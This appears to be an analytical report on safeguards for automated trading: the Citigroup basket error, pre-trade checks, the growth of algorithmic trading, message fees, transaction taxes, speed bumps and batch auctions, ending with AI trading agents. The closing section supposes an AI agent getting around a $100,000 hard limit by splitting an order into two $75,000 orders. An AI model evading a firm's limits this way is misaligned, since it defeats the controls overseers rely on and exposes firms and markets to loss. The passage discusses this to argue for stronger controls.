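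A window then listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. The Bank of England's *Final Notice from BoE and PRA to Citigroup Global Markets Limited* counts 65 of them as hard blocks. The other 646 were soft blocks, and the trader overrode them all with one click. A soft block on the value of the whole basket was triggered, but it showed only a message that the system could not find the value. A second window showed the correct value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

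| What happened to the basket | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader created it by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks cancelled | 58 | $248 billion |
| Execution system rejected | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic checks suspended during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| No check stopped | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of stock in 14 minutes, 24 times what the trader had meant to sell. Some of the shares came from orders that the checks later suspended. The bank would have sold more if the execution algorithm had not been spreading the sales over the day. An index of European stocks fell just over 4 percent within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

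The staff who were supposed to watch for such errors did not stop this one. The usual monitoring team was on leave, and its replacements were phoning other desks and reading the news to find out why the market was falling. A second team e-mailed about the problem 20 minutes after it ended. The trader had noticed an unexpected position on a risk screen at 9:07 and cancelled the orders at 9:10.

Citigroup's hard limit for a single order was $2 billion. The intended basket averaged about $166,000 per stock, so the limit was about 12,000 times the average order. A hard limit on the whole basket would have stopped all the orders. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, but the bank had never added it in London. Another check suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far. Citigroup had loosened that limit from 5 to 15 percent during the market turmoil of March 2020 and did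 not review it until after the accident.

Within two weeks Citigroup had cut the limit on a single order to $250 million, returned the price limit to 5 percent and added a $4 billion limit on baskets. The basket limit is 69 times the intended sale, but the desk needs to be able to place large orders. The client's trade that morning had left the desk with more than $1 billion of exposure.

The SEC had already found limits of this kind at Merrill Lynch, which it fined $12.5 million in 2016 for breaking the market access rule. Merrill's mistaken orders had disrupted trading at least 15 times between late 2012 and mid-2014. One of its limits allowed orders of up to 5 million shares in a stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day.

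### Do the checks restrain programs or make them acceptable?

Hard limits cap how much a program can trade, and at Citigroup they blocked more than half of a huge mistaken order. After the accident, the firm cut its limit on a single order by almost 90 percent, so its programs could no longer send orders as large as before. But the constraint hypothesis also predicts that checks will block orders that firms wanted to send, and neither the Citigroup nor the Merrill Lynch case is an example of this.

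Staged releases are better evidence of constraint. An algorithm that must pass pilot trades and several approvals starts later and trades less at first than one a firm switches on all at once. It is unclear how much of this delay comes from regulation, because a firm that risks its own money has reason to be careful anyway. The FCA did not compare the ten firms with similar firms outside its rules.

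Order checks arguably enable automation because they are themselves automatic. A person who takes ten seconds to approve an order can approve 2,340 in a trading day of six and a half hours. Knight's router made about that many trades in less than two seconds. A firm that trades this fast must either slow down or let other software approve its orders, which the market access rule and RTS 6 both allow. People then approve the trading program, its limits and its release rather than each order.

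The Citigroup accident supports this arrangement. A person missed two chances to stop the basket. Automatic checks cancelled or suspended more than 90 percent of its value, but a person had to cancel the rest.

Firms now depend on automatic checks, but the checks probably did not cause them to automate trading. Firms were willing to let programs trade at high speed well before anyone required checks. Before 2010, some brokers let clients' programs trade with no checks at all. Nasdaq had sold optional checks since 2002, eight years before the SEC adopted the market access rule.

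The CFTC provides more direct evidence that safeguards influenced a regulator. When it proposed its principles in 2020, it said that exchanges were already dealing with most, if not all, of the risks of electronic trading. Quintenz cited industry surveys showing that price limits and trading halts had spread widely since 2010, and argued against a more detailed rule. Existing safeguards were therefore part of the reason the CFTC dropped a stricter plan, as the permission hypothesis predicts. The fight over source code and the majority's general dislike of detailed rules also contributed. The decision let firms keep the freedom they had but did not give them any more.

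There is weaker evidence that the checks led firms themselves to give programs more authority. Many firms in the FCA's review had extended existing algorithms to new markets after fully reviewing them. A manager may well find such a move easier to approve if the program cannot exceed a hard limit. But the FCA did not report whether any firm would have kept its algorithms out of those markets without the checks.

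## How much did automated trading grow after each disaster?

Automated trading in US futures kept growing after Knight Capital's loss, but high-frequency trading's share of the US stock market fell from about 60 percent in 2009 to around 45 percent in 2025. That fall began before the flash crash, and competition among trading firms explains more of it than any safeguard or rule does.

### Futures since 2012

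The best record of automation comes from the CFTC. *Automated Trading in Futures Markets* (Haynes and Roberts, 2019) uses CME Group's trade records from November 2012 to October 2018 to calculate the percentage of trading volume that came from automated orders. Traders mark each electronic order as manual or automated. A 2016 Congressional Research Service briefing gives the CFTC's figures for the first two years.

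| Futures on | 2012–14, percent automated | 2014–16 | 2016–18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currencies | Nearly 80 | 82.7 | 84.4 |
| Stock indexes | 62 | 71.6 | 73.7 |
| Interest rates | 67 | 66.8 | 71.2 |
| Metals | 47 | 54.1 | 67.6 |
| Energy | 47 | 57.5 | 66.5 |
| Agriculture | 38 | 48.5 | 55.5 |

Between the last two periods, the automated share rose in every group, most of all in metals, energy and agriculture, where people had been doing more of the trading. Across all groups combined, it rose from about 65 to 70 percent of CME Group's futures volume. Farm businesses disliked the trend, and in 2017 Markets Media raised the possibility that Congress would step in, as it did in 1958 when it banned onion futures. The automated share of livestock futures still rose from 45.8 to 59.5 percent.

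The first column may not be strictly comparable with the others. The Congressional Research Service describes it as volume with a program on at least one side of the trade, which gives a higher percentage than counting each side separately. Suppose programs trade with each other in 30 of 100 equal trades and with people in another 40. Programs are then on at least one side of 70 percent of the trades, but they make only 100 of the 200 purchases and sales, or 50 percent. If the description is right, automation grew faster before 2016 than the table suggests.

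Haynes and Roberts found one exception among individual contracts, the E-mini NASDAQ 100, whose automated share fell even as its volume rose from 134 million to 176 million contracts. The change came in the first half of 2017. In the E-mini S&P 500, the contract at the center of the flash crash, the automated share rose overall, but trades between two programs became less common after late 2016. Haynes and Roberts left the reasons for future study. Both changes came more than four years after Knight's loss, so they are unlikely to be a delayed reaction to it.

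People also still handled some kinds of trade themselves. In the E-mini S&P 500, programs accounted for 77 percent of ordinary trades but only 32 percent of spread trades, in which someone buys one contract and sells another, for example to move a position from an expiring contract to the next one. Despite the increase in automation, many markets were not significantly faster than before by most of the study's measures, although trading in the fastest category, orders filled within a tenth of a second, did grow.

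The series covers only one exchange group and relies on traders to label their own orders correctly. It starts three months after Knight's accident, so it can show whether automation kept growing but not whether the accident slowed it. Counting trades instead of contracts gives higher figures. Gizmodo's *The Vast Majority of All Futures Trading Is Now Automated* reports on another CFTC study, of eight futures markets, which found that at least 70 percent of trades were automated in every market except livestock. Haynes and Roberts found that 55 percent of trading volume in grains and oilseeds was automated. The difference suggests that automated trades are smaller than manual ones.

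### The high-frequency share of US stock trading

Consulting firms and brokers have made most of the estimates for US stocks. The best known is from TABB Group, a research firm, whose founder presented it to a Senate committee in *Written Testimony to the United States Senate* (Tabb, 2012). The others below come from Skinner's blog post *More Banking Statistics* (2010), a finance newsletter by the consultancy Brattle (2011), Aite Group's *New World Order* (2009), Markets Media's *Spotlight on HFT Dims*, and *How U.S Liquidity is Being Redefined* by O'Connor (2025), an executive at the broker Liquidnet.

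| Period | High-frequency share, percent | Estimate by | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 35 | TABB Group | Skinner |
| February 2009 | More than 60 | Aite Group | Aite Group |
| 2009 | 61 | TABB Group | Tabb |
| 2010 | 56, by value | TABB Group | Brattle |
| September 2012 | 51 | TABB Group | Tabb |
| Early 2015 | About 55 | SEC working paper | Congressional Research Service |
| 2016 | 48 to 50 | Aite Group | Markets Media |
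| August 2025 | About 45 | Liquidnet | O'Connor |

The table doesn't include a more famous number, 73 percent. TABB Group published it in July 2009 and soon cut it to 70 percent, according to Global Custodian's *New TABB Group Research On High-Frequency Trading*. It was an estimate of the share of US stock trading volume that involved high-frequency strategies, which excludes a pension fund's algorithm executing an order over an afternoon. But people have since quoted it as the share traded by algorithms of any kind, and Skinner found Wikipedia wrongly crediting it to Aite Group.

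TABB Group later put the figure for the same year at 61 percent. The word "involved" might explain the difference, if the first estimate counted a whole trade whenever a high-frequency firm was on either side, or TABB may have changed its method. The older figure remained in use. WatersTechnology's *The Industry Needs to Come Together on Policing Itself* noted that in one week of 2012 the New York Times gave the share as 51 percent on Monday and The Australian as 70 percent on Tuesday.

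Estimates based on other definitions are harder to interpret. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2007) cites an estimate that algorithms of all kinds handled a third of US trading in 2007. TABB Group put high-frequency trading, which is only one kind of algorithmic trading, at 35 percent that year, so the two estimates are inconsistent. Tabb told the Senate in 2012 that virtually all US stock trading was automated, because software routes even a 100-share order from an individual. On that definition, the share could hardly rise further, whatever regulators did.

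The 2025 figure combines high-frequency firms with market makers that are not banks, so it probably covers more firms than the earlier estimates. The US stock market has also grown. It traded about 10 billion shares a day in 2009, and 61 percent of that was about 6 billion. It averaged 17.1 billion a day through August 2025, and 45 percent of that is about 7.7 billion. High-frequency firms therefore probably trade more shares now than in 2009, when their share of trading peaked, though stocks priced below $1 have inflated recent volumes. Cboe's *2025 U.S. Equities Year in Review* (2026) puts average daily volume for the full year at a record 17.6 billion shares.

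### Why the share and the profits fell

Profits fell much further than the share did. Tabb estimated that high-frequency firms made $7.2 billion in US stocks in 2009 and $1.8 billion by 2012. The brokerage Rosenblatt Securities estimated $4.9 billion for 2009 and at most $1.25 billion for 2012, according to a New York Times article, *With Profits Dropping, High-Speed Trading Cools Down* (2012). Both estimates imply a fall of about three-quarters in three years.

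Tabb's figures suggest that most of the lost profit came from thinner margins, although The New York Times considered lower trading volume the biggest cause. Volume had dropped on stock markets around the world in each of the previous four years. Tabb estimated that the firms made a profit of 1.3 cents for every $100 of stock traded in the whole market in 2009, and 0.3 cents in 2012. Dividing the firms' total profits by those rates gives roughly $55 trillion of trading in 2009 and $60 trillion in 2012. The rates are rounded, so these totals are rough, but the dollar value of trading doesn't seem to have fallen much. Lower volume can still reduce profits in such a market, because a firm that earns a fraction of a cent on each share earns less when fewer shares trade at higher prices.

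Calmer markets can also reduce margins, because market makers charge wider spreads when prices are volatile. Instinet (2011) found that high-frequency activity increased in August 2011, when volatility rose sharply, although it fell in the volatile early hours of trading. O'Connor likewise thinks that volatility and wide spreads increased high-frequency firms' share of trading in 2025, when the average spread was 50 percent wider than a year earlier. Even then, their share was only about 45 percent. If calm markets had been the main reason for the decline after 2009, the share should have risen back towards 60 percent in a year like 2025.

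Competition fits the evidence better. Mutual funds and other slow investors had adopted automated methods themselves and moved some of their orders away from the exchanges that high-speed traders preferred. Tabb describes this as a normal cycle in which a change in market rules lets sophisticated traders profit at investors' expense, the investors complain, and their brokers fix the problem or lose them as customers. The Congressional Research Service cites a January 2016 academic study that also attributes shrinking profits to growing competition, both among algorithms and from professional human traders who had learned to respond to them.

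The cost of speed made it harder for trading firms to survive. A partner at one firm said on a WatersTechnology webcast that infrastructure was the greatest challenge, and the New York Times found firms of all sizes cutting staff or closing. Virtu, one of the largest, bought struggling smaller rivals. Its president, Douglas Cifu, said there had been a "mythology" that anyone with 90 computers and some Harvard PhDs could turn them on and make money. Something similar may have happened later in futures, where Haynes and Roberts counted 32 percent fewer large traders in gold and 25 percent fewer in crude oil in 2016–18 than in the two years before. Even with fewer large traders, automated volume grew in both groups of products.

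New rules came too late to explain much of the fall in profits. Rosenblatt's profit figure for 2012 was 35 percent below its figure for 2011, which implies about $1.9 billion in 2011. More than 80 percent of the fall from 2009 to 2012 had therefore happened by the end of 2011, when the full market access rule had applied to brokers for only a month. The ban on unchecked orders probably slowed down some firms that had been trading through a broker's code. But Tabb told the Senate that nobody had implemented the rule as written, because that was "next to impossible". The New York Times reported that executives worried about future regulation, but US regulators had so far taken few steps to restrain them.

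Europe offers a rough comparison, since the market access rule and the price bands were American. TABB Group put Europe's high-frequency share at 38 percent in 2010, and the Congressional Research Service put it at about 40 percent in 2016, while the American share fell from 56 percent to around 50. This difference doesn't establish that the American safeguards reduced high-frequency trading, because the US business had grown earlier and was more crowded, and the European estimates are too imprecise. WatersTechnology's *Four years of academic study on HFT yields complicated results* gives a range for Europe of 24 to 43 percent.

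### May 2010 and August 2012

Neither disaster left a visible break in these figures. The share and the profits both peaked in 2009, before the flash crash. By September 2012, a few weeks after Knight's accident, the share had already fallen to 51 percent, and it then stayed at about half for several years. However, these estimates were made a year or more apart by different firms, so they would not show a retreat that lasted only a few months.

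Evidence from the months after the flash crash is better for futures. *The Trading Profits of High Frequency Traders* (Baron, Brogaard and Kirilenko, 2012) uses records that identify each trader in the E-mini S&P 500. In August 2010, three months after the contract's price collapsed, high-frequency traders made more than $23 million trading it, and their profits were unusually high for the risk they took. Those profits gave firms little reason to return to manual trading.

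Knight's loss damaged confidence in the market more than the flash crash had. TABB Group surveyed 260 people who worked in the markets or supplied them. The share who rated confidence as poor or very poor was 15 percent after the flash crash and 34 percent two weeks after Knight's accident. Among asset managers and hedge funds, 30 percent thought slowing the market down would help. Tabb doubted that the loss of confidence had caused the drop in trading, because an election, the euro crisis and low interest rates were also affecting investors.

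The accident also did not drive small investors' orders, Knight's main business, away from automated firms. In 2025, orders that brokers were paid to send out made up 27 percent of US stock trading and 51 percent of options trading, according to a Moody's analysis reported by Investment Executive. Moody's says algorithmic firms trading for themselves handle a growing part of this business.

### Bonds and currencies

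Automation came later to bonds and currencies, which dealers had long traded with clients by telephone. Global Custodian reported that by 2009 a TABB Group analyst had already found high-frequency trading in currencies and corporate credit. The analyst predicted that it would come to dominate markets worldwide unless regulators or legislators sharply changed their attitude.

The prediction was largely right for futures on these assets. Currency futures are the most automated group in the CFTC's data. In the early figures, programs were already involved in about 67 percent of trading in futures on 10-year US Treasury notes and 64 percent in Eurodollar futures. These figures are weak evidence about the much larger trade in the bonds and currencies themselves, where a dealer may still quote a price to a client directly.

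Treasury prices swung sharply on 15 October 2014 for no obvious reason. The automated share of interest-rate futures trading was about the same in the two years after as in the two years before, then rose by more than four percentage points. Automation may have paused in that market, but the CFTC's early figures were described differently from the later ones, which could hide some growth.

### Why firms automated

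Automated trading attracted large investors mainly because it cost less. A fund with a large order once paid a broker on the exchange floor to trade it a little at a time. Hendershott and colleagues explain that as trading became electronic, a program could do the same job more cheaply, and by 2007 virtually every large broker offered one. According to Tabb, institutions in 2011 paid about 1.08 cents a share on orders they mostly directed themselves and 2.05 cents on orders that needed more help from a broker. On the pension fund's sale of 100,000 shares, the difference is $970.

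Trading also became harder to do by hand. The average US stock trade shrank from about 1,500 shares in 1997 to about 300 in 2012, so selling 100,000 shares went from taking about 67 trades to about 333. O'Connor reports that the average on private trading platforms has since dropped below 100 shares, which would mean more than 1,000 trades for the same sale. Programs caused much of this change by splitting orders into smaller trades, and anyone who wanted to trade at that size then needed a program too.

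Market makers had a different reason, which Hendershott and colleagues studied using a change at the New York Stock Exchange. Until 2003, specialists there updated the best buying and selling prices by hand. Early that year the exchange replaced this with software, called autoquote, that published a new price whenever the orders changed. It introduced the software for some stocks before others. Trading programs then had fresher information about the stocks that had switched, and sent more orders and cancellations for them. Comparing the two sets of stocks therefore helps to separate the effect of the programs from other changes in the market.

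The gap between buying and selling prices narrowed for large companies' shares, mainly because traders who posted prices lost less to people with newer information, since a program can withdraw an outdated offer before anyone takes it. The effect on smaller companies' shares was not significant, though the test was weaker there. The version published in 2011 has the same conclusion about large companies.

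Hendershott and colleagues expected the traders who posted prices to earn less as spreads narrowed, but at first they earned more, probably because few firms had good programs yet and those that did could keep part of the savings. Later profits fit this explanation. Early high-frequency firms made a great deal of money, others copied them, and by 2012 most of the extra profit had gone to investors through lower costs or to suppliers of computers and data lines. A firm that stayed manual would have had to match the new prices without the savings from automation.

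None of this required a safeguard. *What do we know about high-frequency trading?* (Jones, 2012) also attributes automation to cost, and dates the start of the improvement in trading conditions to around 1990. Spreads widened in the financial crisis and then resumed their decline. With savings this large, only an expensive safeguard would have stopped firms from automating, and most safeguards adopted after 2010 were cheap.

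### New delegation or busier programs

The automated share of trading can rise because a firm gives a program decisions its traders used to make, or because programs that already made those decisions trade more. Only the first change expands what a program decides. Haynes and Roberts found that trades between two people had mostly fallen faster than trades between a person and a program. They inferred that people were switching to programs or that firms which were already automated had become more active, but they couldn't determine which from trading volumes. The figures also don't cover the limits placed on programs, so a firm could have lowered every limit after Knight's loss while its automated share rose.

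Large investors' use of execution algorithms seems to have grown slowly since 2011, but software has also taken over some decisions about which algorithms to use. TABB Group expected algorithms to handle 35 percent of institutions' US stock trading in 2011, matching human sales traders for the first time, Mondo Visione reported. Coalition Greenwich puts the figure at nearly 40 percent going into 2026, though the surveys may not be comparable. In addition, 36 percent of trading desks now use an "algo wheel", software that chooses which broker's algorithm gets each order, up four percentage points in a year. Traders used to make that choice, and automating it doesn't increase the share of orders that algorithms execute.

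## Which measures did reduce automated trading?

If firms automated mainly to save money, a rule that makes automated orders more expensive should slow automation. Canada's regulator tried this in 2012 by charging for every order and cancellation, and the number of messages traders sent fell by about 30 percent within a month. High-frequency trading also fell after France began taxing share purchases, but Germany's High-Frequency Trading Act had little visible effect. Exchanges' attempts to make speed less valuable mostly left trading as automated as before.

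### Canada's charge per message

High-frequency market makers send many messages for each trade because they change their prices whenever related prices move. Until April 2012 the Investment Industry Regulatory Organization of Canada (IIROC), then the regulator of trading there, charged traders only for what they traded. On 1 April it began charging for each new order, change and cancellation as well.

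Malinova, Park and Riordan (2013), in *Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders?*, used Toronto Stock Exchange records for 248 companies in March and April 2012. They identified the trader codes in the top 5 percent for both total messages and messages per trade. These 94 codes, out of 3,516, sent 82 percent of all messages, and their messages fell by 31 percent from March to April. *High Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades* (2019) reports a fall of about 20 percent in high-frequency firms' daily messages.

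The charge was tiny. Each message cost about $0.00022, and the charge per trade rose from roughly 2.2 cents to 5.5 cents. For the heaviest senders, who averaged 50 messages per trade, the new system added about 4.4 cents to the cost of each trade. The exchange paid these firms a rebate of at least 62 cents on a typical 200-share order. Malinova and colleagues think firms reacted so strongly because they could not work out their bills in advance, since each firm's share of the costs depended on how many messages everyone else sent. The first bills arrived in May, after the study's data end, so some firms may have gone back to sending more messages once they saw how little they owed.

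The spread between buying and selling prices widened by 9 percent. Getco, the trading firm that later merged with Knight, had predicted this in a letter to the regulator. A market maker that updates its prices less often is more likely to trade at an outdated price, so it charges a wider spread to cover that risk.

The effect on other investors was more complicated. The study measured returns by comparing the price of each trade with that day's closing price.

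| Group | Spread paid on market orders | Return on market orders | Return on limit orders | Return on all orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small investors | No significant change | No change | Fell | Fell |
| Institutions | Rose | Almost doubled | No change | No change |

Small investors lost a little because their limit orders, which made up almost half of their trading, more often traded just before the price moved against them. Institutions paid wider spreads but did no worse overall.

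The fee affected only the programs' speed, by making it expensive to revise orders constantly. The programs could still choose what to trade and commit as much money as before.

### Taxes in France and Italy

On 1 August 2012 France introduced a 0.2 percent tax on purchases of shares in large French companies. Buyers owed it only on shares they still held at the end of the day, and the law exempted market makers. In *Financial Transaction Taxes, Market Composition, and Liquidity*, Colliard and Hoffmann (2017) found that high-frequency trading fell by 35 percent, even though the tax hardly applied to it. The likely reason is that slower investors, who did owe the tax, traded less and left fast firms with fewer orders to trade against. In a review of the research, Eichfelder, Noack and Noth (2022) put the lasting fall in all trading at 10 percent or more.

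Smaller French companies and foreign companies listed on the same exchange were exempt from the French securities transaction tax, which gave researchers a good comparison group. *The Impact of the French Securities Transaction Tax on Market Liquidity* (Capelle-Blancard and Havrylchyk, 2014) found less trading in the taxed shares but no significant change in how far an order moved the price. The ECB (2013) compared French stocks with Dutch ones and found no lasting effect on spreads or volatility, which it attributed to the exemption for market makers.

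Colliard and Hoffmann were less reassuring, concluding that lower volume had made the taxed shares harder to trade. They also concluded that modest average effects can be misleading, since volume fell by 20 percent in stocks outside the exchange's scheme for encouraging firms to post prices. They found that shares had moved from short-term to long-term owners, as many supporters of such taxes want.

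France aimed a second tax directly at high-frequency trading. According to Markets Media's *Germany turns its sights on high frequency traders*, the tax was 0.01 percent on orders cancelled or changed within half a second, once these exceeded 80 percent of a firm's orders. If a firm's program sends 1,000 orders of €10,000 each and cancels 950 within half a second, the firm owes tax on the 150 cancellations above the threshold. These are worth €1.5 million, so the tax is €150. The firm has traded at most €500,000, so it pays at least 3 cents per €100 traded. Tabb's figures for US stocks in 2012 imply that high-frequency firms earned less than one cent per $100 traded, so a tax of this size could have wiped out their profit.

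France's tax on cancelled orders raised no revenue in 2012. *The Impact of the French Financial Transaction Tax on HFT Activities* (Veryzhenko, Harb and colleagues, 2017) cites the French government's estimate for this. The tax's exemptions are a more likely explanation than a drop in cancellations. It spared market makers and covered only firms operating in France, so a program run from London owed nothing. High-frequency firms didn't leave the Paris market. In 2015 and 2016 they still supplied about 80 percent of the shares on offer at the three best prices, according to the AMF, France's market regulator.

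In 2013, Italy introduced a similar tax of 0.02 percent on orders changed or cancelled within half a second, above a threshold of 60 percent. It began taxing share purchases at the same time, so the effect of the order tax is hard to isolate.

France has kept the tax on share purchases and raised it twice, to 0.3 percent in 2017 and 0.4 percent in April 2025, according to the industry association AMAFI. Governments found this tax the easiest to keep, but most high-frequency firms didn't have to pay it.

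### Germany's High-Frequency Trading Act

Germany's act of May 2013 was less strict than it sounded. It required high-frequency traders to be licensed and supervised, exchanges to limit the number of orders a firm could send for each trade, and firms to label orders that came from an algorithm. According to research described in The Regulatory Review's *Evaluating Germany’s Success in Regulating High-Frequency Trading* (2016), the main problem the drafters had identified was that nobody could tell whether particular algorithms were manipulating prices. Labels help people detect manipulation, but they don't stop a program from trading.

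The act, in the text published by Eurex, limits orders per trade but allows any ratio that makes economic sense given how easily the security trades, the state of the market or the firm's role. A market maker can therefore justify a very high ratio. Budimir (2014), in *Balancing regulatory requirements*, reported that 15 firms on Xetra, the main German stock market, met the act's definition of a high-frequency trader, and that no member had broken the limit since it took effect in December 2013. Budimir, an executive at Deutsche Börse, which runs Xetra, took this as a sign that the act was working, but a limit set above normal trading would produce the same result. Some firms may have cut back a little to stay under the limit, since they received regular reports on their ratios and could adjust.

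When members of parliament asked in 2018 what the act had achieved, the government replied in the Bundestag's *Hochfrequenzhandel in Deutschland* (2018) that there had been no notable breaches of the order limits and that it had never evaluated the act, because EU rules had replaced it that January. The labels identified algorithmic orders but didn't separate high-frequency trading from other algorithmic trading, so the government could not tell from them whether high-frequency trading had grown or shrunk.

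The reply also cited an ESMA study in which high-frequency trading before and after the act "does not show any clear patterns". That is weak evidence, because ESMA's data covered only May 2013. The act took effect in the middle of that month, but the order limits and licensing deadlines came at least five months later.

Some evidence hints that the act affected prices. Budimir noted that spreads on leading German stocks rose slightly compared with other European markets, but the rise faded in the autumn once it became clear that high-frequency firms would apply for licences. *High-Frequency Trading and its Role in Fragmented Markets* (Haferkorn, 2017) found that prices for the same large German companies on Deutsche Börse and a rival platform moved further apart after the act. High-frequency traders normally close such gaps, so they may have become less active, but this evidence is indirect.

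### Speed bumps

Other measures are meant to make speed less valuable instead of more expensive. Suppose a market maker is offering 1,000 shares at $20.00 when index futures jump, making the stock worth $20.05. The market maker's program sends a request to withdraw the offer while other programs send orders to accept it. If one of those orders arrives first, the market maker loses $50. Market makers cover such losses by charging everyone a wider spread, and all the firms spend money on faster connections just to keep up with each other.

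A speed bump is a short delay between an order's arrival at an exchange and its execution. The US exchange IEX delays incoming orders by 350 millionths of a second so it can update the prices of certain waiting orders before a fast trader reaches them. TSX Alpha, a Canadian exchange, introduced a random delay of one to three thousandths of a second in September 2015. It exempted large orders that only added shares to the market, and the delay gave the firms posting them time to withdraw outdated ones.

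Anderson, Andrews and colleagues (2018), in *Speed Segmentation on Exchanges*, used regulatory records to study Alpha's redesign. Trading costs across Canadian markets did not change materially, either from their earlier level or compared with similar US stocks. The average trade on Alpha grew from 150 to 260 shares. Investors who used Alpha heavily had their orders filled more often, although institutions among them paid slightly more by some measures. Heavy users also sent orders to several exchanges at once less often, because the random delay made such orders hard to time.

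Chen and colleagues had earlier concluded that Alpha made trading worse elsewhere by drawing away small investors' orders, which market makers like because they rarely signal that prices are about to move. Anderson and colleagues, who could identify small investors' orders more reliably, did not find this effect. But Alpha changed its fees and minimum order sizes on the same day it introduced the delay, so neither study cleanly isolates the delay's effect.

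Speed bumps do little to limit algorithms. They mainly protect market makers' programs from other programs, and they delay orders without reducing how many a program can send. On Alpha, Knight's router would have started a few thousandths of a second late and then made almost 1,500 trades a second, as it did without the delay.

### Trading in batches

In 2015, Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed a bigger change, frequent batch auctions. The exchange collects orders for a fraction of a second and fills them together at a single price, instead of handling each order as it arrives. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, explains that orders within a batch count as simultaneous, so arriving a millionth of a second earlier gives a trader no advantage.

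In the example above, the market maker usually has time to withdraw the $20.00 offer before the batch closes. If it doesn't, several traders who know the stock is worth $20.05 compete on price instead of speed and bid it up to about $20.05, so the market maker loses almost nothing. The length of the batch is a compromise, since a very short one brings back some of the competition over speed and a long one leaves prices out of date.

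Taiwan's stock exchange provides the best real test of batch auctions. It cut the interval between auctions from 25 seconds to 5 between 2010 and 2014, and one study that Aldridge cites found better trading conditions overall at the shorter interval. After the exchange switched to continuous trading in 2020, smaller and medium-sized companies' shares became easier to trade and their prices more accurate, while large companies' prices improved only marginally. But faster traders took more of the gains, and individual investors in smaller stocks lost more. This is good evidence that five seconds is too long for many stocks, though it is much weaker evidence about batches lasting only a tenth of a second.

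European exchanges also run periodic auctions alongside continuous trading, but these do not test the idea properly either. ESMA found in 2019 that 99.9 percent of orders in these auctions were tied to prices set elsewhere, so the auctions depended on the continuous market they were supposed to improve on. According to *Minimalist Market Design* (2024), no major exchange has adopted frequent batch auctions.

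### Why restriction stayed rare

A 9 percent wider spread is easy to measure and to blame on a regulator. The benefit of avoiding a crash is harder to measure or to credit to a regulator, because the crash might never have happened anyway. US officials also believed that automation had made trading cheaper. In June 2014 Mary Jo White, then the SEC's chair, praised those savings while asking staff to draft a rule against aggressive short-term trading when markets are fragile, according to the Congressional Research Service. The SEC never adopted that rule. None of the three bills in Congress at the time that would have taxed trades became law.

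Competition also made it risky for an exchange to act alone. If one exchange slows trading, brokers can send their orders to another. Fast firms also pay exchanges extra for direct data feeds and for space to put their computers next to the exchange's, and those services are worth less where speed matters less. Taiwan's exchange had no domestic rival for the stocks it listed, which probably made it easier for the exchange to keep trading in batches for so long. Countries face a similar problem, as the French tax on cancelled orders illustrates.

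The industry also lobbied. Getco objected to the Canadian fee, and its forecast about spreads proved correct. Deutsche Börse's comments on the draft German act, *Kommentierung „Gesetz zur Vermeidung von Gefahren und Missbräuchen im Hochfrequenzhandel“*, defended high-frequency trading and asked for changes to the clause on fees for excessive orders. The EU based its own rules for algorithmic trading largely on the German act, as Gomber and Nassauer explain, so supervision and testing became the European model instead of charges on messages.

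### Did regulators give up too much?

The best argument for choosing safeguards over restrictions is that fees and taxes are badly suited to preventing accidents. Knight's program made about 4 million trades. At Canada's rate of 5.5 cents a trade, it would have owed about $220,000, compared with a loss of more than $460 million, and fees don't make a faulty program stop trading. An automatic limit of the kind the market access rule already required would have stopped it, and would cost traders almost nothing on a normal day. Restrictions might have made the flash crash worse if they had driven away market makers, since the main problem was a shortage of buyers.

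The argument that regulators gave up too much mostly concerns harms other than runaway programs. Safeguards don't limit the race for speed, which costs investors money through wider spreads. The Bundesbank (2016) found that high-frequency traders in German futures contributed disproportionately to short-term volatility, and that those who posted prices often withdrew when markets became volatile. It also warned against a sweeping judgment of high-frequency trading, and one of its two data sets covered only two weeks. International Banker's *Could High-Frequency Trading Slow Down the Real Economy?* (2026) cites studies finding that high-frequency trading affects companies' cost of raising money and how much they invest, though the effects vary by company.

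The costs of restriction were also modest where researchers measured them. Small investors in Canada paid no more to trade immediately, and the French stock market has operated with a tax on purchases for fourteen years. American regulators rejected restrictions, and the CFTC also abandoned a plan to make trading firms check their own orders, even though these checks would hardly have slowed an ordinary program.

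Regulators had good reason to prefer hard limits to fees for preventing another failure like Knight's, although they could have enforced those limits sooner. Their choice is harder to defend when it comes to the speed of trading, because they had so little evidence about the alternatives. They could have gathered some by moving some stocks to short batch auctions and leaving similar ones trading continuously. Researchers had already learned a lot from such a comparison, using the New York exchange's staggered introduction of autoquote in 2003.

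## How much authority are firms giving AI trading agents?

In mid-2026, trading firms were still using AI agents mainly for research and similar support work, although one large US broker let its customers' agents choose and buy stocks without asking first. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that works towards a goal by choosing its own steps. Professional traders say they are wary of letting agents handle their orders, and the Bank of England has begun to ask whether existing safeguards would be enough if many agents traded at once.

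### Written rules and chosen steps

Suppose the pension fund again wants to sell 100,000 shares. A conventional execution algorithm follows a rule that someone wrote in advance, such as selling 9 percent of each minute's volume. Anyone who reads the rule can work out what the program will do at any level of volume. Some newer algorithms learn their rules from past data, and those rules are harder to read, but the algorithms still make only the decisions their designers assigned to them.

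A firm might instead tell an agent in plain English to sell the shares by Friday without pushing down the price. The agent could read the company's news, write a program to estimate how many shares the market will absorb, choose a broker's algorithm and change its plan on Wednesday after a profit warning. It might also sell index futures as a hedge, even though the instruction didn't mention futures. *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a speech by the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, describes such systems as able to "autonomously chain together sequences of actions".

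An AI trading agent's scope depends on which accounts and tools it can reach, whereas a conventional algorithm is limited to what its programmers built. A firm therefore has to narrow an agent's scope deliberately. For example, an agent that can use a futures account can trade futures unless something blocks it.

### Checks, tests and switches

Pre-trade checks are least affected by this change. They apply to the order, not the reasoning behind it, so a hard limit of $100,000 blocks a $150,000 order from an agent just as it would from any other program. But the agent may then try to get around the limit by sending two orders of $75,000. Limits on running totals therefore matter more than limits on single orders, and the agent must not be able to change either. Someone also has to add up the totals across brokers.

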